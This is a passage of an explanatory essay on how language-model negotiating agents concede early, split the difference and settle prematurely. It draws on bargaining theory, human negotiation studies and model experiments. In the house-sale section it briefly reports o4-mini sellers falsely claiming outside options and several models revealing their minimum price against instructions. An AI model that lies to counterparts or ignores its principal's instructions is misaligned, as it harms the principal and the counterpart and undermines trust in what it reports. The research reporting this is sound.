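# Soft bargaining and premature agreement between language-model negotiators

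## What does it mean for a negotiating agent to be soft, or to agree too early?

Language-model agents are programs that use a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out tasks for a person or firm, called the principal. Some now negotiate. Walmart, for example, uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, as Liang and Xu note in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026). Sometimes both sides use an agent. Several researchers report that such agents concede early, meet in the middle, stay close to the first number proposed and settle within a few messages, while others have found slow or stubborn bargaining. Soft bargaining means yielding more to the other side than the principal's interests call for. Premature agreement means accepting terms when bargaining on, looking elsewhere or walking away would have been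 worth more to the principal.

One example of this pattern is the sale of a used folding bike in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an office marketplace where Claude agents traded employees' belongings on their behalf. Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, ran the agents on both sides. The buyer's agent posted that it wanted a bike of any kind and had up to $100 to spend. The seller's agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike that needed some repair, asked "around $75", and said it was open to discussion. The buyer's agent pointed to the tires and the latch and proposed to "meet in the middle at $55". The seller's agent suggested splitting the difference at $65, and the buyer's agent accepted.

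Each side named one price, then moved by $10 to agree on $65. The first appeal to the middle is a little odd, since $55 is halfway between $75 and $35, and nobody had offered $35. But $65 is exactly halfway between the two prices on the table. The buyer's agent had also revealed its budget before hearing any price. One or both agents may have bargained softly, and the basic ideas of bargaining theory show what else we would need to know to tell.

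### What each side stood to gain

The seller had a lowest price, below which it would be better to keep the bike, and the buyer had a highest price, above which it would be better to go without. These are their reservation values, the worst terms each principal should accept. Anthropic gave every participant's agent $100 for the whole market, so the $100 was a limit on the buyer's total spending, not the buyer's reservation value for this bike.

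Anthropic's account gives no reservation value for either side, so take two invented ones, $40 for the seller and $90 for the buyer. Any price between $40 and $90 then leaves both principals better off than no deal. That range is the bargaining zone, and its width, $50, is the surplus, the total gain that a deal creates. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, write the two gains as

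seller's gain = price − seller's reservation value

buyer's gain = buyer's reservation value − price

with both gains at zero if the talks fail. At $65 the seller gains $25 and the buyer gains $25. On these numbers each side gets half of the surplus, and it is hard to call either agent soft.

Reservation values depend in turn on the outside option, which is what a principal gets if this negotiation ends without a deal. If another colleague had already offered $70 for the bike, it would have been premature for the seller's agent to accept $65. But an outside option does not always change the price. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, gives the example of a house that the seller values at £50,000 and the buyer at £70,000. If the two are equally impatient, he expects them to split the £20,000 surplus evenly and settle on £60,000. A firm offer of £59,000 from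 a second buyer doesn't change this, because the seller would still rather have £60,000 than leave and take the lower offer. If the second buyer makes a firm offer above £60,000, the first buyer has to match it.

Patience also matters. In Muthoo's example, a buyer who desperately needs a house may end up paying £69,000 to a seller who is in no hurry. The buyer gets only a twentieth of the surplus but may still have bargained sensibly, since waiting would have been worse than paying that price. A small share can therefore result from a weak position, and an agent whose principal needs the item today should concede sooner.

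In an older sense, "soft" describes a bargainer's manner. URI ADVANCE's *Don't Bargain Over Positions* (2004), a workshop handout, reproduces a table from the negotiation manual *Getting to Yes*, by Fisher, Ury and Patton. The table's soft bargainer treats agreement as the goal, changes position easily, discloses the bottom line, yields to pressure and accepts one-sided losses for the sake of a deal. The hard bargainer refuses to change position, makes threats and demands one-sided gains. A soft manner often goes with a poor result for the principal, but it need not. One participant in Project Deal wanted to come across as "nice and not a haggler" among coworkers, and that impression may be worth a few dollars to that person.

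### How two agents bargain

Most experiments follow the same basic procedure, which *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) describes in detail. Each agent receives a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions. The prompt tells the agent what it is buying or selling, what the possible outcomes are worth to its principal, and usually that it should keep this information private. The agents then take turns sending messages. Neither can see its counterpart's instructions or reasoning, so it learns about the other principal only from these messages. On each turn, an agent can make an offer, accept the last one, or reject it and leave. If neither agent ends the talks, they stop after a set number of turns.

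Bargaining protocols vary widely between experiments. Zhang and colleagues let an agent write whatever it likes but make it state its decision and its price separately, and they forbid it to take back a concession. Liang and Xu's agents bargain over a quantity and a payment together, and delay shrinks the value of the deal. Project Deal had hardly any protocol. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what to sell, what to buy and at what prices, and Anthropic turned the answers into a system prompt. The agents then traded in a Slack channel without asking the employees to approve anything.

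Soft bargaining does harm because an agent's acceptance binds someone else, and the agent has only the information in its instructions. A person who haggles badly for themselves at least knows what the thing is worth to them and can stop.

### Four behaviours and their measures

Early concession means that an agent makes most of its movement in its first few offers. Measuring it takes both the size of the concessions and their timing. Older work on automated negotiation describes a buyer's rising offers with the curve

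p(t) = p_min + (p_max − p_min) · t^(1/e)

where t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline, and p_min and p_max are the lowest and highest prices the buyer will offer. With e = 1 the offers rise evenly. With e = 2 the buyer has made 71% of its total concession by half-time, and with e = ½ only 25%. The usual name for the early pattern is "conceder" and for the late one "boulware". Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, attach the two names the other way round, which does not fit the formula as they print it.

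A single exponent cannot describe an agent that holds firm, gives way in the middle and then holds firm again. Shah and colleagues therefore fit an S-shaped curve to each agent's offers,

y(x) = d + b · tanh(ax − c)

where x is the turn, a is the pace of concession and b is half the total distance the agent moves. They draw two measures from it. Burstiness is the pace times the distance, after rescaling, and gives the peak rate of concession. The Concession-Rigidity Index is 1 − 1.32/(|a|T), where T is the number of rounds and 1.32/|a| is the length of the stretch in which the agent concedes fastest. An index near 0 means steady yielding from start to finish, and an index near 1 means one short burst.

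I would not read either number as a direct measure of softness.

An agent that gives everything away in a single turn also gets an index near 1, and so looks rigid. The burst falls on turn c/a, but neither measure includes c, so neither can distinguish an early collapse from a late one. A simpler measure is the share of its bargaining room that an agent gives up with each offer. With the invented values, the seller's agent had $35 between its opening price and its minimum, and gave up $10 of that, or 29%, after one counteroffer. The buyer's agent gave up the same share when it accepted.

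Splitting the difference means settling halfway between the two latest offers. The measure is the distance between the final price and that midpoint, which is zero for the bike. The midpoint of the offers is easy to confuse with the midpoint of the bargaining zone. With reservation values of $40 and $90, both are $65. With values of $20 and $70, the middle of the zone is $45, and splitting the difference between the offers, still $65, gives the seller most of the surplus. The habit is also easy to exploit. If the seller's agent had opened at $95 and the buyer's agent had still answered $55, the halfway price would have been $75.

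This is one route to anchoring, in which an early number, usually the first offer, pulls the final terms toward it. Researchers commonly measure anchoring by the correlation between first offer and final price over many negotiations. This correlation can mislead, because a seller with a high reservation value has good reason both to open high and to close high. A better test changes only the opening and holds the reservation values fixed. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports such a test, in which higher opening prices from the seller generally led to higher final prices. For deals with several attributes, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, likewise found that the opening shaped the final terms more than the principals' priorities did.

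Quick settlement is the easiest of the four to measure, by counting the rounds before somebody accepts, but the hardest to interpret, because the right number depends on how much the parties lose by delaying. Liang and Xu compared nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba with the equilibrium of their bargaining game, the theoretical solution for fully rational players. The models took 2.98 rounds on average, which was slow compared with the 1.25 that rational players would need. But three rounds may be far too few when waiting loses nothing and the counterpart is still making concessions. Judging an agreement premature therefore requires an estimate of what the next offer would have been.

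### Why the transcript is not enough

Of the four measures, all but the share of room given up can be calculated from the messages alone, and the bike sale looks soft on most of those. But the same messages could come from very different bargains. The reservation values below are all invented, and the price is $65 throughout.

| Seller's minimum | Buyer's maximum | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
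| $40 | $90 | $25 | $25 |
| $20 | $70 | $45 | $5 |
| $60 | $100 | $5 | $35 |
| $70 | $100 | −$5 | $35 |

In the second row, the buyer's agent got a tenth of the surplus. In the third, the seller's agent did little better, and in the fourth it sold at a loss and should have kept the bike. The exchange could be word for word the same in all three cases. Another run of the same market gives only a hint. In that run, the same buyer got the same bike for $38 from a seller's agent running the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. That sale was a mistake if the seller's minimum was $40, but the seller still made $18 if it was $20.

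Most experimenters avoid this problem by assigning the reservation values themselves. But when two language models bargain and the seller takes 80% of the surplus, they still can't tell whether the seller bargained well or the buyer bargained badly. Zhang and colleagues deal with this by replacing one of the models with a simulated counterpart. Fixed, partly random rules decide its offers, acceptances and exits, and a language model only puts those decisions into words. Every agent under test faces the same set of cases. Because the experimenters know the rules, they can also compute how well the best possible strategy would have done and estimate how far each agent fell short of it. This control makes the test less realistic, since the best reply to a simulator may not be the best reply to a person or to another company's agent.

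### Why a high rate of agreement proves little

The share of negotiations that end in a deal is easy to record, and it sounds like a success rate. It is only half of what the principal cares about. If no deal is worth zero, then

average gain = share of negotiations that end in a deal × average gain per deal

An agent that closes every deal and gains $10 each time earns its principal $10 per negotiation. An agent that closes only four deals in five but gains $25 on each earns an average of $20 per negotiation, so it is the better agent despite closing fewer deals.

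Zhang and colleagues found gaps of this sort among models current in spring 2026. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% of the deals that were possible and kept 52% of the surplus in them, while Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3% and kept 70%. A script with no language model, which gave up 30% of its remaining room with every offer, also closed 99.9% but kept only 39%. Ranking the three by deals closed would therefore tie the script with Doubao for first place.

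Agreement can also be the wrong outcome. If the seller needs at least $70 and the buyer can pay at most $60, there is no bargaining zone, and any price they agree on leaves at least one principal worse off than no deal. A good agent walks away, which lowers its agreement rate. Even where a zone exists, an agent can accept a price outside it. Of the 9,840 negotiations in Liang and Xu's study, 98.9% ended in agreement, but the least capable group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of their negotiations. For the two stronger groups, the figure was 0.6% or less.

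When a negotiation covers more than price, agreement also doesn't show that the two sides found the best deal available. Albayaydh and Zhao had two Llama models divide two goods that their principals valued differently. When offers had to follow a fixed format, every negotiation ended in a deal, but on average the deals achieved only 76% to 84% of the maximum combined value for the two principals.

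## When does a soft bargain cost one principal, and when does it cost both?

Neither principal received the value that Albayaydh and Zhao's Llama models left unclaimed. When a soft bargain wastes value like this, both principals could do better, so both have a reason to want better agents. But if a seller's agent sells a bike too cheaply, the buyer gains whatever the seller loses and has no reason to complain.

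### Bargaining over price alone

Take the folding bike again, with reservation values of $40 and $90, so that each side gains $25 at a price of $65. Now suppose the seller's agent gives way early and settles at $50. The seller gains $10 and the buyer gains $40. The total is the same, because the price cancels out:

(price − 40) + (90 − price) = 50

The early concession cost the seller $15 and gave the buyer $15. If one model bargained for both buyers and sellers and was equally soft in each role, these transfers would even out over many deals, though a particular seller could still lose a lot.

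But holding out can destroy surplus. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) studied two players who take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1. Each player fully knows the other's preferences. Each round of delay reduces the value of a share to a fraction d1 of what it was for player 1, and d2 for player 2.

Let x be the share that player 1 keeps when proposing, and y the share that player 2 keeps when proposing. Player 1 has to offer only as much as player 2 could get by refusing and waiting a round, which is worth d2 · y. The same reasoning applies to player 2, so

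x = 1 − d2 · y

y = 1 − d1 · x

Substituting the second line into the first gives Rubinstein's result:

x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1 · d2)

With a surplus of $50 and both fractions at 0.9, the opener keeps $26.32 and offers $23.68. The other player accepts at once, because refusing would bring $26.32 a round later, which is worth $23.68 now. If the second player is less patient, with a fraction of 0.8, the opener keeps $35.71. Rubinstein also solved a version in which each round costs each player a fixed amount. There the opener gets the whole surplus if its cost is lower, and only an amount equal to the other player's cost if its own is higher.

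So an agent that accepts the first offer may have bargained perfectly. Two stubborn agents who took two extra rounds to reach the same division would have wasted 19% of the surplus, or $9.50 of the $50.

Two rational negotiators with full information may still delay a deal. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, this can happen when both are patient enough and what they earn while they disagree depends on how each behaves in the meantime, as it might for a union and an employer with no contract.

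Most negotiators know much less than Rubinstein's players, so they can learn from each other's delays. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) describes a seller who makes all the offers to a buyer whose value is private. A buyer who badly wants the good loses more by waiting, so when a buyer refuses an offer and waits, the seller has reason to believe the buyer values the good less. The seller then lowers the price. A buyer's agent that never refuses an offer can't send this signal, so its principal pays more.

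### Bargaining over several issues

Suppose a buyer and a seller have to agree on a delivery date and the length of a warranty. Getting its way is worth 70 to the buyer on delivery and 30 on the warranty, and the seller's values are reversed. They can also compromise on either issue, in which case each gets a proportional share of its value for that issue.

| Terms | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
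| Each issue halved | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Buyer gets three-quarters of both issues | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Buyer gets its way on delivery, seller on the warranty | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Buyer gets its way on delivery and two-sevenths of the warranty | 78.6 | 50 | 128.6 |
| Buyer gets its way on the warranty, seller on delivery | 30 | 30 | 60 |

A seller's agent that gives up three-quarters of every issue is soft in the same way as in the bike sale. Compared with an even split, it moves 25 from its own principal to the buyer, and the total stays at 100. When the agents halve each issue, neither gives up more than the other. But if they accept that split because it seems fair, each principal gets 20 less than it would have from trading across issues.

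A principal loses little when its agent concedes on the issue that principal cares about less. Each percentage point of the warranty that the buyer gives up lowers the buyer's payoff by 0.3 and raises the seller's by 0.7. On delivery, the figures are reversed. An agent that gives way on whatever the counterpart mentions can therefore end up in the bottom row, where each principal has won the issue it cares about less. A hard bargainer can also profit from trading concessions without leaving either principal worse off than under the even split. In the fourth row, the buyer takes all of the improvement and the seller still has 50.

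This is difficult because each agent sees only its own column of the table. The agents could state their priorities openly, but a counterpart could then exploit the information. They could instead offer whole packages. For example, the buyer's agent could propose two packages that are each worth 70 to its principal: all of delivery and none of the warranty, or four-sevenths of delivery and all of the warranty. The seller gets 70 from the first and about 13 from the second. The buyer's agent learns from the seller's choice which issue matters more to the seller, without giving up any value for the buyer.

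Yao, Brett and colleagues (2021) pooled earlier studies and found that frequent offers covering several issues at once predicted joint gains, even after accounting for how much information the negotiators shared. In a second study, with senior managers, negotiators with little trust in the other side made such offers more often than trusting ones did, which suggests that distrust and joint gains can go together, at least among managers. The offers helped most when negotiators looked at the deal as a whole instead of piece by piece.

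### Making a deal when there is no bargaining zone

If a seller needs at least $80 and the buyer values the good at $60, a deal at $70 costs each of them $10. The price again decides only how they divide the total, which is now a loss:

(price − 80) + (60 − price) = −20

Both principals lose only if both agents go past their limits. If the seller's agent holds at its limit of $80 and the buyer's agent gives in despite a limit of $60, the buyer bears the whole $20 loss. The seller's agent has protected its own principal, but the two principals together still lose $20 unless its firmness prevents a deal.

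Agents that split the difference can easily agree on a price when there is no bargaining zone. A seller's agent that opens at $90 and a buyer's agent that answers $50 will meet at $70. The harm depends on how often the zone is missing. Suppose the seller's and the buyer's reservation values are each equally likely to fall anywhere from $0 to $100, independently of each other. Half of all pairs then have no zone. If the agents close every deal anyway, the losses on the bad deals cancel the gains on the good ones, and the average total gain is zero, the same as if no one had traded.

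### Stopping the search too early

An agent can also agree too early by ignoring other sellers. Suppose three sellers would each independently offer a buyer a gain that is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $60. Taking the first offer brings $30 on average. The chance that all three offers fall below x dollars is (x/60)³, so the best one averages $60 × 3/4 = $45. Settling with the first seller costs the buyer $15 on average.

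Whether anyone gains the $15 the buyer loses depends on why the offers differ. If the sellers have identical goods and costs and differ only in price, the loss is a transfer to the seller who makes the sale, as in the bike sale. If all three charge the same price but one good suits the buyer better, nobody collects the $15, and the total gain is $15 lower. In both cases, the seller with the best offer loses the sale two times out of three because the buyer's agent never asked for that offer.

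Looking further has its own cost. If the best offer so far brings a gain of g, a new offer beats it with probability (60 − g)/60, and when it does, the improvement averages (60 − g)/2. One more look is therefore worth

(60 − g)² / 120

Suppose a buyer's gain from each seller's offer is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $60. If the buyer's best offer so far gives a gain of $10, looking at one more offer adds almost $21 on average, but if the gain is already $50, it adds only 83 cents. If each look costs $5 and earlier offers stay open, the buyer should stop once an offer gives a gain of at least about $35.50. The first offer is good enough about 41% of the time, and accepting it otherwise is premature. An agent that can message another seller almost for free should be pickier than a person who has to drive across town, though good offers sometimes expire while the agent looks.

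### When two soft agents do better than two hard ones

In the cases so far, softness has left at least one principal worse off, except where delay was expensive. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analysed a kind of bargain in which softness can benefit both principals. The buyer and the seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise there is no deal and no second round.

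In the best-known example, each side knows its own value and knows only that the other's is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The seller's value is s and the buyer's is b, and 1 represents $100.

Honest bidders submit their true values, so they trade whenever b is above s. That happens half the time, and the gap between the values then averages 1/3. The average gain over all pairs is therefore 1/6, or $16.67, and the halfway price splits it equally.

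But each bidder has a reason to shade, which means to ask for more or bid less than the true value. Consider a seller thinking of raising the ask slightly. If the deal still goes through, the price rises by half the increase. If the buyer's bid was only just above the old ask, the deal fails and the seller loses ask − s. Suppose the buyer's bids spread evenly up to some highest bid Q. At the best ask, the two effects balance:

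ask − s = (Q − ask) / 2

ask = (2/3)s + (1/3)Q

The buyer faces the same problem in reverse. If A is the lowest ask,

bid = (2/3)b + (1/3)A

The lowest ask comes from a seller with s = 0, so A = Q/3. The highest bid comes from a buyer with b = 1, so Q = 2/3 + A/3. These two equations give Q = 3/4 and A = 1/4, and the strategies become

ask = (2/3)s + 1/4

bid = (2/3)b + 1/12

The two strategies form an equilibrium because each is the best reply to the other. The bid reaches the ask only if (2/3)(b − s) is at least 1/6, which means the buyer's value must exceed the seller's by at least 1/4.

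Suppose the seller will accept no less than $40 and the buyer will pay no more than $90. The seller asks $51.67, the buyer bids $68.33 and they trade at $60. If the buyer's limit is $60 instead, the bid drops to $48.33, which is below the ask. The deal fails, although a price of $50 would have left each of them $10 better off.

To find what this costs over all pairs, note that a positive gap of size d has probability density 1 − d. The strategic bidders gain

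∫ d(1 − d) dd, from d = 1/4 to d = 1, which equals 9/64

against 1/6 for honest bidders. The ratio is 27/32, or about 84%, as Ausubel and colleagues also report. The failures are frequent but mostly small: 7/16 of the deals that would have benefited both sides don't happen, yet only 5/32 of the value goes with them.

The figures below cover the case where only one side shades. They apply the same formulas to values from $0 to $100, except that a seller never asks for less than the good is worth to it. Without this exception, the formula would put the asking price below the seller's value whenever that value is above $75.

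| Bidders | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | $8.33 | $8.33 | $16.67 |
| Seller shades, buyer honest | $10.68 | $5.21 | $15.89 |
| Both shade | $7.03 | $7.03 | $14.06 |

An honest bidder is soft because its principal would do better with an agent that shades its bids, whatever the counterpart does. But when both agents are honest, each principal does $1.30 better than when both shade. This is a prisoner's dilemma, where each side's best individual choice leaves both worse off. Two principals who could bind each other would therefore choose honest agents.

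### Why better rules do not remove the problem

Perhaps the fault lies with the sealed bids, and a cleverer procedure would let strategic bidders realise every gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that none exists under fairly general conditions. Their theorem covers one buyer and one seller with private, independent values, each spread continuously over a range. If the two ranges overlap, so that nobody can be sure beforehand that a gain exists, no procedure can do all of the following at once:

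- produce a trade exactly when the buyer's value is higher
- leave each side free to stay out if it expects to lose
- work without money from outside
- hold up when each side acts in its own interest.

The difficulty is giving both sides a reason to be honest. A procedure can do this by charging the buyer the seller's stated value and paying the seller the buyer's stated value, so that neither can improve its own price by lying. If the seller's value is $40 and the buyer's is $60, the buyer pays $40 and the seller receives $60. Each gets the full gain of $20, and an outsider has to supply the missing $20. When values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate that the necessary subsidy is at least 1/6 on average, as much as the entire average gain from trade.

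They also show that, for this example, no equilibrium of any bargaining game with voluntary participation yields larger expected gains than Chatterjee and Samuelson's, so strategic bidders can't exceed 84% even with more rounds of haggling. Ausubel and colleagues extend the theorem to bargaining over time, provided both sides discount the future at the same rate. A deal that would have failed may then be delayed instead.

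In practice even 84% may be hard to reach, because both sides must walk away from deals they know to be good. In 7/32 of all pairs, the sealed bids reveal that the buyer values the item more than the seller does, but the rules forbid a trade. Two people in that position would probably start talking again. If they expect to, they have less reason to follow the original strategies, and Ausubel and colleagues note that even an initial round of talk may upset the equilibrium.

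The theorem has limits that matter for real markets. If everyone knows that the seller's value is below $50 and the buyer's is above it, both always gain by trading at a fixed price of $50. Adding traders also helps. With m buyers and m sellers in one market, the lost share of the gains from trade shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m², so a market with ten of each should lose very little. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* adds that efficient trade can be possible without Myerson and Satterthwaite's assumption that the value of money to a trader is simply added to the value of the good.

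The theorem does not rule out two agents realising all of the gains if both tell the truth even when lying would get them a better deal. But if only one is honest and its counterpart shades, as in the middle row of the table, the honest agent's principal gets a worse deal.

Candour can be worth even more when the seller knows something about the good that matters to the buyer. Ausubel and colleagues discuss an example based on Akerlof's work on used cars. Suppose a bike is worth between $0 and $100 to its seller, depending on its condition, with every value equally likely, and is always worth one and a half times as much to the buyer. Every sale would create a gain. But if the buyer offers $60, only sellers who value their bikes at $60 or less will accept. Those bikes are worth an average of $30 to their sellers and $45 to the buyer, so the buyer overpays on average. The same is true at any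 other price, and Ausubel and colleagues show that no voluntary procedure produces any trade between strategic parties in this case. A seller's agent can make the sale possible again if it reports the bike's condition truthfully and the buyer can trust the report. In Project Deal, the seller's agent said before the haggling began that the folding bike needed some repair. That may have weakened its position on price, but this kind of disclosure lets a buyer risk a purchase.

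### What research on people adds

Studies of human negotiators can test whether kind bargainers find the deals that benefit both sides. *Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation* (De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon, 2000) pooled 28 studies of negotiations in which the parties could create value together. It compared prosocial negotiators, who care about both sides' results, with egoistic ones, who care about their own. It also sorted the studies by resistance to yielding, which is how reluctant the negotiators were to lower their demands.

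The prosocial negotiators argued less, did more joint problem solving and reached higher joint outcomes when resistance to yielding was high or unknown, but not when it was low. This supports Pruitt and Rubin's dual concern theory, in which good joint deals need concern for oneself as well as for the other party. Deutsch's older theory of cooperation and competition emphasizes the cooperative motive alone. The pattern is a little less clear because nobody can say how firm the negotiators were in the studies with unknown resistance.

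The delivery and warranty example suggests why firmness would help, as long as some deal can still satisfy both sides. Two obliging agents with no firm demands can settle on halving both issues, which gives each of them 50. If each insists on at least 60, halving is no longer acceptable, and they have to either find a trade across issues, such as the one that gives each of them 70, or give up. But if each insists on 75, they need 150 between them when only 140 is available, and the talks fail.

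In a related meta-analysis, *Goal Setting in Distributive and Integrative Negotiations*, Hossiep, Harnack and Bürkner (2020) found that negotiators with more difficult goals got better results for themselves, whether they were only dividing a fixed amount or also had room for joint gains. Making the goal more specific had no detectable effect on individual results. If these findings carry over from people to language models, they would favour giving an agent an ambitious target over a merely precise one.

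Concern for the relationship can also make people stop looking for a better deal. Curhan, Neale and colleagues (2008), in *Relational accommodation in negotiation*, tested this with pairs of strangers in a simulated negotiation over a job inside a company. Some pairs read that the company was egalitarian, others that it was hierarchical. The egalitarian pairs reached economically less efficient agreements but built more relational capital, roughly the goodwill and trust that people take from a negotiation. Curhan and colleagues call this pattern relational accommodation and expect it when both parties put the relationship first. Because they assigned the company descriptions, their results are better evidence of a cause than a comparison of naturally friendly and unfriendly negotiators would be.

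Pairs of women in the same experiment also reached lower joint economic outcomes than pairs of men. This fits the theory but is weaker evidence for it, because researchers can't assign gender at random. Personality may matter too. In *Negotiators who give too much*, Amanatullah, Morris and Curhan (2008) link economic costs to anxiety about relationships and to unmitigated communion, a concern for others so strong that people neglect their own needs. They studied both bargaining over a fixed amount and bargaining with room for joint gains.

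Building a good relationship doesn't always mean giving up money, though. *Relationship Building in Negotiation*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, describes five studies from 2026 by Townsend, Kray and Delecourt, with more than 2,000 participants. In one, MBA students negotiated face to face and rated their partners. They rated women higher for fairness, listening and building trust, and were more eager to negotiate with them again. Yet men and women reached similar economic outcomes. The women's warmer manner apparently did not involve giving more away, whereas Curhan's egalitarian pairs gave up money that neither person received.

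Goodwill of that kind is worth little to a principal who will never meet the counterpart again, but a firm that buys from the same supplier every month might sensibly accept a somewhat worse contract to keep it. The principal has to be the one who wants that exchange, though, and telling an agent to be tougher is not a reliable remedy. De Dreu (2014), in *Negotiating Deals*, concludes from research on human negotiators that pressure from the people they represent often makes it harder to create value for both sides.

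## Do language-model agents concede earlier than people do?

Most experiments on negotiating agents pit one language model against another, so they can't show whether a person with the same instructions would have held out when a model seller gave in. Studies that also include people give mixed results. Small OpenAI models sold a house for the lowest price the seller could accept, while people agreed on a price in the middle. In a trading game, GPT-4o made more generous offers than people did, but groups of GPT-4o agents and groups of people ended up with similar gains. GPT-5 took the larger share of the surplus when it negotiated against business students at the end of a negotiation course.

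### Selling a house

Shah and colleagues took a house sale from an earlier experiment with human bargainers. Both sides knew the asking price of $240,000. The seller's reservation value was $225,000 and the buyer's was $235,000, which left a surplus of $10,000. Shah and colleagues reused the human negotiations and ran 100 more with each of four small OpenAI models, with the model playing both buyer and seller. The table covers the version in which the two sides wrote freely to each other. The gains are calculated from the median price, and the last two columns give the Concession-Rigidity Index.

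| Bargainers | Median price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Buyer's index | Seller's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $6,500 | $3,500 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $8,700 | $1,300 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $10,000 | $0 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $10,000 | $0 | 0.008 | 0.58 |

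The GPT-4.1-mini buyer typically paid the lowest price the seller could accept, so it took the whole surplus. Shah and colleagues interpret this buyer's index of 0.008 as a sign of over-compliance, but if either side was soft, it was the seller.

The index is misleading because a buyer that never moves can get the same score as one that concedes a little on every turn. An index of 0.008 means that the steepest part of the buyer's fitted curve takes up about 99% of the talks. A buyer that bids $225,000 every time could get this score, because the curve fitted to its flat line of bids can be so gentle that its steepest part spans the whole negotiation.

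Burstiness, the peak rate of concession, supports the second explanation. The GPT-4.1-mini buyer's burstiness was 0.18, the lowest in the experiment, against 0.39 for human buyers, so it conceded slowly, by very little, or both. Shah and colleagues also report an "anchor" for each side, which they define in one place as the first offer and in another as the centre of the fitted curve. This buyer's anchor was $225,000, the same as its median final price, so under either definition there is little sign that it conceded.

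The sellers' indexes are no more reliable. The GPT-4o-mini seller had the highest index, slightly above that of human sellers, but typically sold for its minimum. A seller that drops to its minimum in one step also scores as rigid.

The sellers' messages provide more direct evidence of early concession. Sellers running on GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini often disclosed their minimum early, against their instructions. Once a buyer knows that the seller will take $225,000, it has no reason to pay more. Conceding early didn't always mean being honest, though, as o4-mini falsely claimed to have outside options 7% of the time, compared with 3% for people.

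The models didn't settle unusually fast. They took between 5.0 and 6.2 turns, compared with 5.6 for people. When Shah and colleagues allowed negotiators to exchange only numbers, people still settled at $230,000, and GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini still settled at $225,000, so the sellers' weakness did not depend on persuasion.

### What the buyers and sellers knew

The models' instructions may explain part of this. Shah and colleagues print the prompts for another set of house sales, in which they varied each side's bargaining power. Those prompts give the buyer a target price of $225,000, which is exactly the seller's minimum, and a limit of $235,000. The seller's prompts mention an asking price of $240,000, which is more than the buyer can pay.

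If the main experiment used the same figures, the buyers were following instructions when they bid $225,000. Shah and colleagues instead interpret these bids as a failure to assert value or to work out how much room there was to bargain. Their description of the human experiment mentions only the private valuations, so people may have bargained without such a target.

The instructions may also partly explain the human result. Both sides received recent sale prices for similar homes. The three sales listed in the appendix work out at between $124 and $125 per square foot. At that rate, a house of 1,846 square feet is worth about $230,000, the midpoint of the bargaining zone. Shah and colleagues credit people with recognising the range within which they could bargain, but two people who looked only at the sale prices would have arrived at the same number.

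Some models settled at very different prices when the prompt changed. When the prompt left out the description of the house and the recent sales, GPT-4.1-mini settled at a median of $225,000 in all six combinations of bargaining power. With that information, its medians ranged from $230,000 to $233,800, which gave the seller between 50% and 88% of the surplus. o4-mini settled at $235,000, the highest price the buyer could accept, when the prompt described a buyer with good alternatives and no hurry. GPT-4o-mini mostly stayed at $225,000 with or without the extra information.

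GPT-4.1-mini can be a soft seller under one prompt and a soft buyer under another. Shah and colleagues also conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but four small models from one company can't support such a broad claim.

### Trading chips

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared people with larger models in a game that allowed no talking. They recruited 216 people to trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each colour, and the games used two, three or four colours. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone. Every other colour had a private value for each player, drawn at random between 10 cents and $1.

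On each turn, one player offered chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two decided separately whether to accept. If both accepted, one of them was chosen at random to make the trade. The game ended after nine offers, three from each player. Each person played two games and received their gain from one of them in cash.

Qian and colleagues then replayed the same games with groups of GPT-4o agents and groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents, both in versions from May 2024. They also wrote a "Bayesian agent", a program specific to this game. It keeps a probability for every set of values the other players might have and proposes the trade with the largest expected gain. Whenever someone accepts or refuses an offer, it rules out the values that don't fit that response.

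The language models' offers have been described as conservative, meaning that the proposer gained little and left a lot for whoever accepted. For example, suppose green chips are worth 50 cents to both players, while blue chips are worth 90 cents to the proposer and 20 cents to the other player. If the proposer offers seven green chips for four blue ones, they give up $3.50 for chips they value at $3.60, so they gain 10 cents. If they offered four green chips instead, they would gain $1.60. Either trade creates $2.80 in total, but the seven-chip offer gives $2.70 of it to the other player.

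If players accept whenever they would profit, at least one of the other two will accept the generous offer of seven chips 98% of the time, and the even swap of four chips only 69% of the time. But the proposer then gains an average of about 10 cents from the generous offer, compared with $1.11 from the even swap.

The results for the three-colour game look much like this example. The last two columns are averages over accepted offers.

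| Traders | Share of the maximum total gain | Proposer's gain | Chips given per chip requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
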